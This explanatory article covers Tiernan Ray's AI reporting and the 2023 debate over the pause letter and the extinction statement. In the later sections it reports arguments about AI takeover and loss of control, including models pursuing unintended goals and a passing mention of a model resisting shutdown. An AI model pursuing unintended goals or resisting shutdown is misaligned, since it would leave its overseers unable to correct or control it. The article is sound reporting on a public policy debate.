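# Tiernan Ray and the 2023 debate over the AI pause letter and the extinction statement

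## The pause letter and the extinction statement

Tiernan Ray is a technology journalist. According to his biographical page, *About Tiernan Ray*, he has covered the industry since 1994 and writes about artificial intelligence for the news site ZDNET. He was reporting on AI in the spring of 2023, when two public warnings divided the researchers and executives he wrote about.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which soon became known as the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement, a single sentence, at the end of May. Both followed the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in late 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. It could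 write working code and pass a simulated bar exam, and FLI's letter called for a pause in training any system more powerful than it.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its founders include its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found Skype. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Others first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign. Elon Musk's name dominated the headlines. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*,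 but Tegmark said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the companies could not agree on one quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

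Training here means the long and costly computation that produces a new model. During the pause, companies could still sell their existing models, and researchers could still study and improve them. FLI wanted them to focus on making those models more accurate, more transparent and easier to interpret. It said the pause would affect only the very small number of developers able to go beyond GPT-4.

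FLI wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make any system that complied "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and a very high one for a technology that, by FLI's own account, its makers could not reliably predict or control. FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, a system of audits and certificates, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption. It conceded in its FAQ that six months was too short for all of this. The pause was meant to start the process and help build the political will for the rest.

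FLI argued that AI companies should agree to pause together because they were in a race that none could leave on its own. It believed the labs would like a pause but felt pressed to keep training larger models because their rivals did. FLI thought a public commitment by all of them would ease the pressure on each, so it insisted that the pause be verifiable and include every key actor. OpenAI had written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used for them. FLI quoted this passage in the letter and replied that the point was now. As precedents, FLI cited the restraint societies had shown over human cloning and human germline engineering and, in the FAQ, the halt scientists called on some recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference set rules for them.

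The letter presents the risks as four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? The list runs from damage that AI systems were already doing in 2023, or were close to doing, to what the literature calls existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible collapse of human prospects. The letter does not use the word "extinction". FLI did not rank the risks, and said in the FAQ that it also took seriously present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power.

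In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, his first-day report for Fortune, Kahn (2023) noted that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. FLI gave a partial answer in an FAQ two days later. According to the FAQ, most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could apply to all runs above some threshold. A regulator can in principle count chips and hours before a run begins, whereas a model's abilities become apparent only after training. But FLI named no figure, and the proxy is loose, since a developer with better methods or data can get a more capable model from the same computation. The FAQ is also inconsistent, since its opening answer describes the target as models "larger than GPT-4", while the letter's criterion was power.

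### Who signed, and who did not

The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but reached the news on 29 March, when Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatories. By Friday 31 March the total was above 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A PDF that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May has 27,565, and the institute's page *FLI Open Letters* now gives 31,810.

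Two other published counts do not fit this series. The FAQ, dated 31 March, gives over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, which can hardly both fit within Reuters' total for the same day. FLI kept revising the page, so the figures may be from a later date. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, published within days of the letter's release, reports more than 30,000 signers, which is more than FLI displayed in May. Perhaps that count included signatures that had not yet been verified.

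The researchers who signed included Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks; Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University; and John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network. Signatories from business included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed. So did a few research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, including a co-founder of FLI, but nobody from OpenAI did.

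Some people signed the letter without fully agreeing with its central demand. Marcus told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Within days of signing, Mostaque wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. FLI responded that signatories need not agree "a hundred percent". That is reasonable, but it makes the number of signatures a better measure of alarm than of support for a moratorium.

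Some of the signatures were fake. Someone had shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and people began adding names that weren't their own. Before the press embargo lifted, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, were both listed near the top. Altman's name was the stranger of the two because signing would have meant calling on his own company to stop work. When Gorrell asked about the names for *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, FLI's Anthony Aguirre replied that both were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. After the embargo, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added.

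Readers of the online forum LessWrong found two more forged signatures in the discussion thread *FLI open letter*. One was Xi Jinping's, which nobody was likely to believe for long and whose entry misspelled "People's Republic". The other was that of Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta. It could do real damage because LeCun had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and his name implied a consensus among the field's founders that did not exist.

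FLI responded by hiding new signatures while still collecting them. In a notice under the letter, it said that its vetting had to catch up and that it had directly verified the names near the top. It told Vice that it had confirmed every signatory by direct communication. From then on, it checked each new signatory before showing the name. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they did not trust any of the list.

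### One sentence on extinction

CAIS, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, released its 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It does not describe how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, or what anyone should do about it.

The omissions were deliberate. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times report, Hendrycks explained that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry but disagreed about the particular risks and remedies. He thought a list of thirty interventions would dilute the message. He also told Fortune that in a longer text "people might object to small details". The pause letter, with its undefined threshold and half-hearted signatories, was a recent example of this problem.

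The preamble to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) *Statement on AI Risk* sets out a second purpose. Experts found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and CAIS wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many of them took those risks seriously. Common knowledge requires people to know that others share their belief. Researchers may each worry in private but assume that their colleagues would laugh at them, and a public list of names corrects that assumption. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who says he initiated the statement, gave a similar reason to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He testified that for most of his career human extinction was a taboo subject in the field, and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private.

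More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed on the day of release. Hinton's name came first. He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio signed, and so did the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. CAIS also gathered names from outside the field, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. LeCun had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that no leader from Meta had.

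CAIS avoided the trouble over forged signatures by collecting names differently. It first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it spread from them to the big laboratories, where employees added their names. CAIS confirmed signatories by email or through personal contact. The resulting list was far shorter than FLI's but far more reliable on its first day. Gates, whose name had been forged on the pause letter, signed the CAIS statement.

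### Signing one and not the other

Several people, including Bengio, Russell and Mostaque, signed both documents. Many others signed only one, not necessarily because they had changed their minds. Signing the extinction statement means agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority. The pause letter calls for a specific action, so signing it means accepting further claims on which people who fear AI equally may differ: that the time to stop is now, that six months without large training runs would help, that GPT-4 is the right place to draw the line, and that governments should step in if the companies refuse. Someone could consider extinction a serious risk and reject all four claims. Someone else could sign the pause letter out of worry about propaganda and the power of a handful of companies, but think extinction far-fetched.

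Circumstances also affected who signed. Hinton was still at Google in March, and Meyer (2023) reports in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hinton was holding back from criticising any company while he worked there. Musk and Wozniak, the best-known business figures on the pause letter, did not sign the extinction statement.

Altman is the clearest case because he explained his position. At an MIT event on 13 April, he said the pause letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He also objected that an earlier version had described OpenAI as already training GPT-5, telling the audience, "We are not and won't for some time". He thought the letter had left out real safety issues in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which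 a halt to new training would not have addressed. But he agreed with "parts of the thrust", according to Business Insider, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between the end of training and release.

In May he told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and called for regulation. He also supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, and with two colleagues he proposed an international agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. These positions are consistent with the extinction statement, which calls for making the risk of extinction a global priority. He had objected to the remedy proposed in the pause letter, and the statement doesn't propose one.

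Meyer's explanation was less flattering. He argued that a text without detail appealed to people like Altman because it played up the power of their technology and left their companies free to do as they liked. Altman's signature is consistent with either explanation. But according to Altman, OpenAI was not training GPT-5 that April, so a six-month pause might not have delayed its next flagship model much. OpenAI would still have had to accept outside verification and a limit set by someone else.

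## Ray's reporting on AI claims in 2022 and 2023

No ZDNET article by Ray about the pause letter or the extinction statement has been found, so his opinion of them is unknown. His other work from the period shows whom he listened to when experts disagreed about AI, and how carefully he checked what they told him.

Ray came to AI from financial journalism. He spent more than a decade at Barron's. According to SmartPlanet's *Tiernan Ray*, he was technology editor there and wrote a daily markets blog and a weekly column, both called Tech Trader. He also worked for ComputerLetter, a newsletter about venture capital investment in technology. By 2019 he was writing for Fortune about the AI chip start-up Cerebras and about bias in hiring software. The media database Prowly lists his ZDNET headlines from 2025. One includes the claim that AI is "not 'reasoning' at all". Most of the others are about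 whether an AI product works or makes money, and none is about catastrophic risk.

Ray certainly wrote an essay that ZDNET published in October 2022, since a blog post that excerpts it, *AI Goal is not Intelligence?* (2022), reproduces his byline. The other ZDNET articles discussed here are probably his too, though they circulate in reprints that omit the byline. In two of them, the interviewer raises much the same objection with each guest, and it is the one Ray built his essay around. Another credits its pictures to him. Only the essay is firm evidence of his opinions.

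### The LeCun interview and Marcus's reply

In June 2022 Yann LeCun posted a position paper on how machines might reach human-level intelligence. That September, in the ZDNET interview *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he explained at length why he thought most of his colleagues were taking the wrong approach.

LeCun's main argument was that a large language model can predict the next word because it can give every word in the dictionary a probability, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He had once favoured systems that tried to predict the missing parts of images, but he told ZDNET that the results had been "a complete failure". The problem mattered to him because he believed that animals learn mostly by watching the world, and that machines would have to do the same to get even the common sense of a cat. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a program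 learns from rewards for its actions, could contribute only a small part of what machines needed to learn.

His alternative was a system that predicts a simplified description of a scene and ignores the rest. A self-driving car needs to anticipate other cars, pedestrians and a child running after a ball, but not how the leaves will move on the trees by the road. In LeCun's design, an encoder would discard such details before the system made any prediction. To plan, the system would search for the actions that minimize a cost function, an idea he traced to control theory of the 1950s and 1960s. He admitted he might meet obstacles he could not overcome.

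ZDNET's headline was that most of today's approaches "will never lead to true intelligence". LeCun's own words were milder. He called the popular methods "necessary but not sufficient" and said researchers who relied on ever larger models were "not wrong", since such a model might be one component of an intelligent system. ZDNET conceded in its introduction that his paper implied the stronger claim without stating it.

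The interviewer objected that companies were making their models bigger because it worked, and that people building self-driving cars might not care whether the cars had common sense. LeCun replied that he had nothing against scaling, and that fully autonomous cars without common sense were entirely possible. But their makers would have to map the whole world and program special behaviour for every strange case, so he expected a better method to replace that approach.

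The interviewer was much less demanding about the personal disputes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had complained that his own papers already contained LeCun's main ideas. When LeCun dismissed the complaint, the interviewer said that one shouldn't believe everything on social media. LeCun then said that Gary Marcus was a psychologist who had contributed nothing to AI and had never published a peer-reviewed paper on it. ZDNET printed this too, although a search of Marcus's publications would have shown it was false.

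Marcus emailed ZDNET a list of five peer-reviewed articles, including papers in *Artificial Intelligence* and *Communications of the ACM*. ZDNET inserted the list directly below LeCun's remark and did the same with two replies from Schmidhuber. Readers of the full transcript now see the claim and the answer together, which is better than a correction at the foot of the page. But ZDNET's introduction still includes the line about Marcus's lack of any contribution, with only a general note about rebuttals at the top.

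Marcus's second complaint, in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022), written the day after the interview appeared, was that he had made nearly all of LeCun's points before, mostly in a 2018 paper that LeCun had called "mostly wrong". He pointed out that the headline was not a quotation from LeCun.

ZDNET then interviewed Marcus in October, in *AI critic Gary Marcus*. When he said that neither LeCun nor ZDNET had checked the claim about his publications, the interviewer apologised and agreed that it should have been checked. Marcus spent the rest of the interview arguing that he and LeCun agreed on most of what mattered. Both thought that making models larger would not produce general intelligence, that reinforcement learning was inadequate, and that machines needed common sense and a model of how the world works. As an example of what was missing, he cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language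 model, which chose the table when asked whether it would rather take advice from a young child or a brilliant table.

They still disagreed about the remedy. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit facts and rules, because he thought symbolic methods coped better with situations unlike the training data. LeCun had told ZDNET that he didn't know how to add symbolic reasoning to a neural network. Marcus also believed that much of the mind's structure is innate, and he said LeCun would like a machine to learn everything. Marcus offered a paper he had written with the computer scientist Ernie Davis on how people reason about containers, such as a cup with holes in it. He doubted that its theory was right but thought it framed the problem, and he said LeCun had no working theory to replace it.

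ZDNET's handling of the quarrel improved as it went on. At first it published a Turing Award winner's false and damaging claim about a critic without challenging it, though the claim was easy to check. The critic then got a printed correction, an apology and a long interview, but he had to ask for the correction.

### Ray's own view of AI claims

Ray gave his own opinion on 28 October 2022 in *AI's true goal may no longer be intelligence*. He argued that industry had stopped asking whether its machines were intelligent and cared only about whether they worked. His examples were AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3, which companies were starting to use to answer their staff and customers. He wrote that the concerns of LeCun and Marcus seemed "quaint" next to such successes.

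He didn't mean that they were wrong. He argued that sceptics used to dismiss every achievement in AI as not real intelligence. Now people casually called anything labelled AI intelligent, and some would call a chatbot sentient if it produced enough fluent sentences. Ray thought this loose talk drowned out careful critics like LeCun and Marcus and let people with other agendas use the word "intelligence" for their own purposes.

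Ray's main example was an article in the magazine Fast Company by the computer executive Michael Hochberg and the retired Air Force general Robert Spalding. They warned that the stakes in training artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, "could not be higher". They said that AI already replicated the mind's unique capabilities and might become the ultimate propaganda tool. Ray called the article "brilliantly confused" and its account of what AI programs could do "wildly exaggerated". He wrote that most scholars would agree that AGI was "by no means close".

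He named no scholars for that last point. LeCun and Marcus both thought the field needed new ideas, but Marcus had just told ZDNET that they were, in some sense, in the minority on the limits of scaling. The two prominent sceptics were therefore poor evidence of what most researchers believed. Marcus's remark doesn't contradict Ray, since someone could believe that larger models would eventually be enough and still expect AGI to take decades.

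Ray wrote the essay a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months before the pause letter, so it is not a forecast of what he would say about the letter, even though the letter also opens its list of questions with propaganda. He was disputing a claim about what existing programs could do. The extinction statement makes no such claim, and a reader could agree with all of Ray's objections to Hochberg and Spalding and still sign it.

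### "Not particularly innovative"

In January 2023, ZDNET reported LeCun's opinion of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. LeCun had spoken to a small group of journalists and executives on Zoom. ZDNET noted that the host, Collective[i], sells AI software for sales teams. Cade Metz of The New York Times asked whether the public would ever associate Meta's AI laboratory with breakthroughs the way it did OpenAI.

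LeCun said that Meta would produce such things, including tools to help small businesses make advertisements. He also questioned the premise, tracing the techniques behind ChatGPT to work done outside OpenAI. Google had invented the Transformer, the type of neural network ChatGPT uses. Bengio had built an early neural language model some twenty years before. LeCun himself had long championed self-supervised learning, in which a system trains on raw text without human labels. He credited DeepMind with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the developers use the rankings to improve it. He saw OpenAI's contribution as good engineering, and said he wasn't going to criticise the company for that. He compared ChatGPT to Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

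Most of LeCun's claim about where the techniques came from is sound, but his credit to DeepMind is too simple. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly wrote the 2017 paper that brought learning from human preferences to deep neural networks. ZDNET repeated LeCun's version, which left out OpenAI's part. It also introduced his remarks by saying that "scholars of AI" disagreed with the public about ChatGPT, but he was the only scholar it quoted, and he worked for a competitor. It printed no response from OpenAI or an independent researcher.

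Other journalists noticed the conflict of interest. The next day, Carpenter (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, that ZDNET's headline read like "a classic case of Silicon Valley sour grapes". Fortune's own headline called LeCun's point "only half the story". Popular Science thought LeCun had a good point but asked where the rival tools from Google and Meta were.

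LeCun had answered that question during the talk. ZDNET reported him saying, with a laugh, that Google and Meta "both have a lot to lose by putting out systems that ...". If he was right, OpenAI differed from its rivals in its willingness to release an unreliable product, which a list of techniques would not show. That difference mattered more to the pause debate than who had invented the Transformer, because FLI based its case on companies feeling pushed to keep up with one another.

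### From secrecy to open source

Two weeks before the pause letter became public, ZDNET reported on a talk by Bengio about a closely related subject, in the same Collective[i] series, in *ChatGPT's success could prompt a damaging swing to secrecy in AI* (2023). Bengio expected commercial pressure to end the habit of publishing research openly. He thought this would slow progress, because laboratories build on one another's papers, and would be bad for ethical reasons too. He also worried about haste. He said small companies routinely take risks with untested software, but now Google and Microsoft felt compelled to join the race, and he had heard people wonder whether they would be as careful as before. The caution LeCun had described in January seemed to be weakening.

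Bengio saw some good in the excitement over ChatGPT, which he called a "wake up call" for governments and companies that had ignored the field. ZDNET's mid-March coverage also included a tweet in which LeCun shared Bengio's concern about secrecy, regretting that laboratories were publishing less. Bengio signed the pause letter later that month.

ZDNET's next article on the subject, *With GPT-4, OpenAI opts for secrecy versus disclosure* (2023), is unusual because the criticism is Ray's own. OpenAI had published a 98-page technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Ray showed that OpenAI had disclosed less with each version. OpenAI described the first GPT's design in detail in 2018, initially withheld the trained GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and offered GPT-3 only as a cloud service, though still with technical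 specifications. The article calls GPT-4 "a complete enigma", but also quotes OpenAI's promise to share more with some outside parties. It is more rigorous than the January story because Ray could compare documents instead of relying on anyone's word.

When FLI proposed a limit on training runs soon afterward, nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly where that limit would fall, because the company had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4.

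In early May, ZDNET reported on another Collective[i] talk, this time by Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, in *Why open source is essential to allaying AI fears* (2023). Mostaque presented himself as the opposite of OpenAI. He argued that hospitals, schools and banks would not trust their private data to a model whose workings they couldn't inspect. He saw a business opportunity in selling them open models trained on licensed data, and he wanted small models that would help people rather than an AGI that would replace them. ZDNET discussed his plans alongside other open projects of that spring, such as those built on Meta's LLaMA model, but quoted nobody who thought releasing powerful models openly might be dangerous.

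The fears in the headline were business customers' fears of wrong answers, bias, unethical output and copyright infringement. The article does not mention the pause letter, which Mostaque had signed, with reservations, about five weeks earlier.

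## The rebuttals, the replies and what has happened since

Some of the earliest objections to the pause letter came from researchers whose work FLI had cited in it. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and FLI cited several papers in support. One was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

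### Present harms

Bender complained that the paper did not support the claim. It was about existing language models, not hypothetical machines that could compete with people. It warned that companies were building ever larger models without weighing the costs, but she and her co-authors had never thought the danger was that AI was too powerful. Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI had also cited, had argued that the AI of the day could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She pointed out that it did not need human-level intelligence to do so.

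Tegmark replied that when FLI cites someone, it claims only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This does not address Bender's objection, which was to that sentence.

On 31 March 2023 the four researchers published a joint response through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The passages that PC Gamer quotes list harms including "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The four agreed with some of FLI's proposals but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They also denied that society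 had to adapt to whatever the companies built, since the race to larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". FLI might have agreed with much of this last point, because a call for a pause makes sense only if people can choose to stop.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the related charge that the letter fed the hype around AI. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, calls the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. For each of FLI's fears, the post names a harm that was already happening. FLI worried about floods of propaganda, but the post argues that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, and that the more serious problem is people trusting a model that gets things wrong.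 The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, the post points to artists whose work companies had used without payment and to workers paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT, though a pause in training new models would not have helped either group.

Techdirt quotes Narayanan calling the longer-term fears "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. But he also called the letter's questions about replacing humans "ridiculous".

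He developed the point when the extinction statement appeared. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, which the three believed was the usual view, then harms that governments could reduce now should come first. The three added that a reckless or malicious person using AI could do the same damage long before any machine goes rogue.

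Hendrycks answered the complaint about priorities in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, saying it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Societies do manage several risks at once, but his critics could agree and still object that attention and money are limited.

Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped construct the extinction statement, had a better reply in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present and future harms have some of the same causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make a system do what they intend. Brauner and Chan cited a health system's algorithm that was meant to direct care to the neediest patients. It used past spending as a proxy for need, and because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is pressure to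 replace people with machines before anyone has checked the machines properly. The Dutch tax authority did this when it relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with such cases and with more dangerous systems later. Brauner and Chan conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on future ones, since an audit for bias will not by itself reveal whether a model would resist being shut down.

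The critics were right about the present harms, and a pause would have been a poor remedy for those harms. Their claim that talk of extinction crowds out other work is harder to test. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one episode a year since the pause letter in which safety fears have taken over the policy debate. This count is evidence of what people were discussing, but it does not show that lawmakers would otherwise have addressed data theft or content moderators' pay.

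### The case against a pause

LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the pause in an online discussion in April 2023. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* is a transcript of most of it. LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism". He was willing to have governments regulate products, as they do drugs and aircraft, but thought that restricting research would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer. He compared AI to the printing press, which the Catholic Church had resisted and the Ottoman Empire had stopped. He said the Ottoman Empire became "an intellectual backwater" as a result.

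LeCun's distinction between products and research gave his case against the pause less support than it seems to. Later in the same conversation, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research. FLI wanted to stop only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, so by his own description a pause would have mainly affected product development. He could still object that governments should wait until a company offers a product to the public, but that is an argument about when to regulate.

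Ng mainly argued that a pause would delay better models that would help people in education and health care. (VentureBeat's report of the event, *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*, credits this passage to LeCun.) Ng also thought a pause was unworkable, because competing laboratories and countries would not slow down voluntarily, and government enforcement would be "terrible innovation policy". He preferred safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, most of which FLI had also asked for.

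Ng also argued that if artificial general intelligence was 30 or 50 years away, a six-month pause at the start could hardly matter. He rejected FLI's comparison with the Asilomar conference. Researchers in the 1970s, he said, had faced a real danger that a virus would escape from a laboratory, whereas an escaping AI would have to outsmart billions of people, which he considered implausible "for decades or maybe centuries".

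The letter drew opposition from people who disagreed about how AI should be developed. In his newsletter that month, *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023), Ng thanked Bender and Narayanan for exposing the hype. Yet he wanted to build something better than GPT-4 as soon as possible, while Bender had spent years warning against the rush to larger models. AI Snake Oil questioned whether containment could work at all, since the know-how was widespread and a model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a laptop.

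Ng was more tentative about the extinction statement. In *Existential risk I don't get it* (Ng, 2023), he wrote that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" because he respected some of the people who were worried, and that he had arranged to talk to several of them.

### Whether machines would try to take over

LeCun's main argument against existential risk is that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He made it in *Scientific American* in 2019 with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, and later repeated it to Ng. He said a creature must want to dominate others before it will try. Humans and other social animals have that drive because they are social, but non-social animals have no use for it. An AI system would have only the objectives given to it by its designers, who could make it submissive. He found it very unlikely that people would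 be clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but unable to give it good objectives.

He also thought the discussion was premature, like trying to design seatbelts before there was a car. Language models had been trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day, but he thought they understood the world only superficially. A teenager, by comparison, could learn to drive in about 20 hours.

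Hinton and Bengio took the risk from more advanced systems seriously enough to sign the extinction statement. The two sides disagreed less about dates than the tone of the debate suggests. Brauner and Chan report that Hinton expected AI to surpass human abilities broadly within five to 20 years. LeCun told Ng there was "no question" that machines would match or exceed human intelligence in the next few decades. Brauner and Chan answered the seatbelt argument by saying that even 20 years is a short time to build international institutions.

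In their account, people could lose control even if no machine wanted power. Because companies compete and automation is cheaper than staff, people may hand over more and more decisions to AI systems in business, government and the armed forces. If those systems pursue goals people did not intend, people might be unable to take the decisions back. The health algorithm is a small example of the mistake LeCun thought unlikely, because its designers were able to build a working system and still gave it the wrong objective.

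Hinton put the same objection more generally in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he told a Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Training a model on people's ratings yields answers they like, he argued, but does not ensure that the system is pursuing the goals they intended. He added that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, and compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. LeCun can reply that people design the AI they supervise, which no other supervisor has been able to do. So the two sides disagree mostly about how well people can specify and check a machine's objectives, which is partly an empirical question.

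### The motives of the signatories

Critics aimed the charge of self-interest mainly at the extinction statement, because the heads of the leading AI companies had signed it. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that it was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!", though he added in an email that most of them meant well. Lazar and his co-authors were more concerned with regulation, arguing that the executives had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". They also distrusted people who wanted both to profit from bringing fire and to be the firefighters.

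Brauner and Chan replied that most signatories, including themselves, were academics who did not work for industry. That is a good defence of the list as a whole, but not of the executives on it.

If the executives were marketing their products, that is a reason to give their warnings less weight, but it is not evidence that the products are safe. Someone selling a powerful product has a reason to call it dangerous whether or not it is. LeCun's and Ng's views would call for the same caution, since LeCun worked for Meta, Ng worked for a company that taught people to build AI, and neither stood to gain from a pause. The complaint about regulation is separate and applies even if the danger is real, because a licensing system might both reduce the risk and protect the companies that can most easily afford a licence.

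LeCun and Bender were both still making the charge in May 2026. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun says chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender calling the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", though by the end of the year there was a good deal of evidence for those claims.

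### Events up to December 2026

No pause took place, and companies went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4. Ng was right that the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. This does not prove that a pause was impossible, because no government tried to impose one.

Those models now prove major mathematical theorems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. These results count heavily against many critics' low expectations of language models in 2023, including AI Snake Oil's complaint that the letter depicted them as "much more powerful than they really are". They also weaken Ng's argument that six months could not matter, which assumed decades of slow progress. They do not show that extinction is likely, because a system can be very good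 at mathematics without having harmful goals or the means to pursue them.

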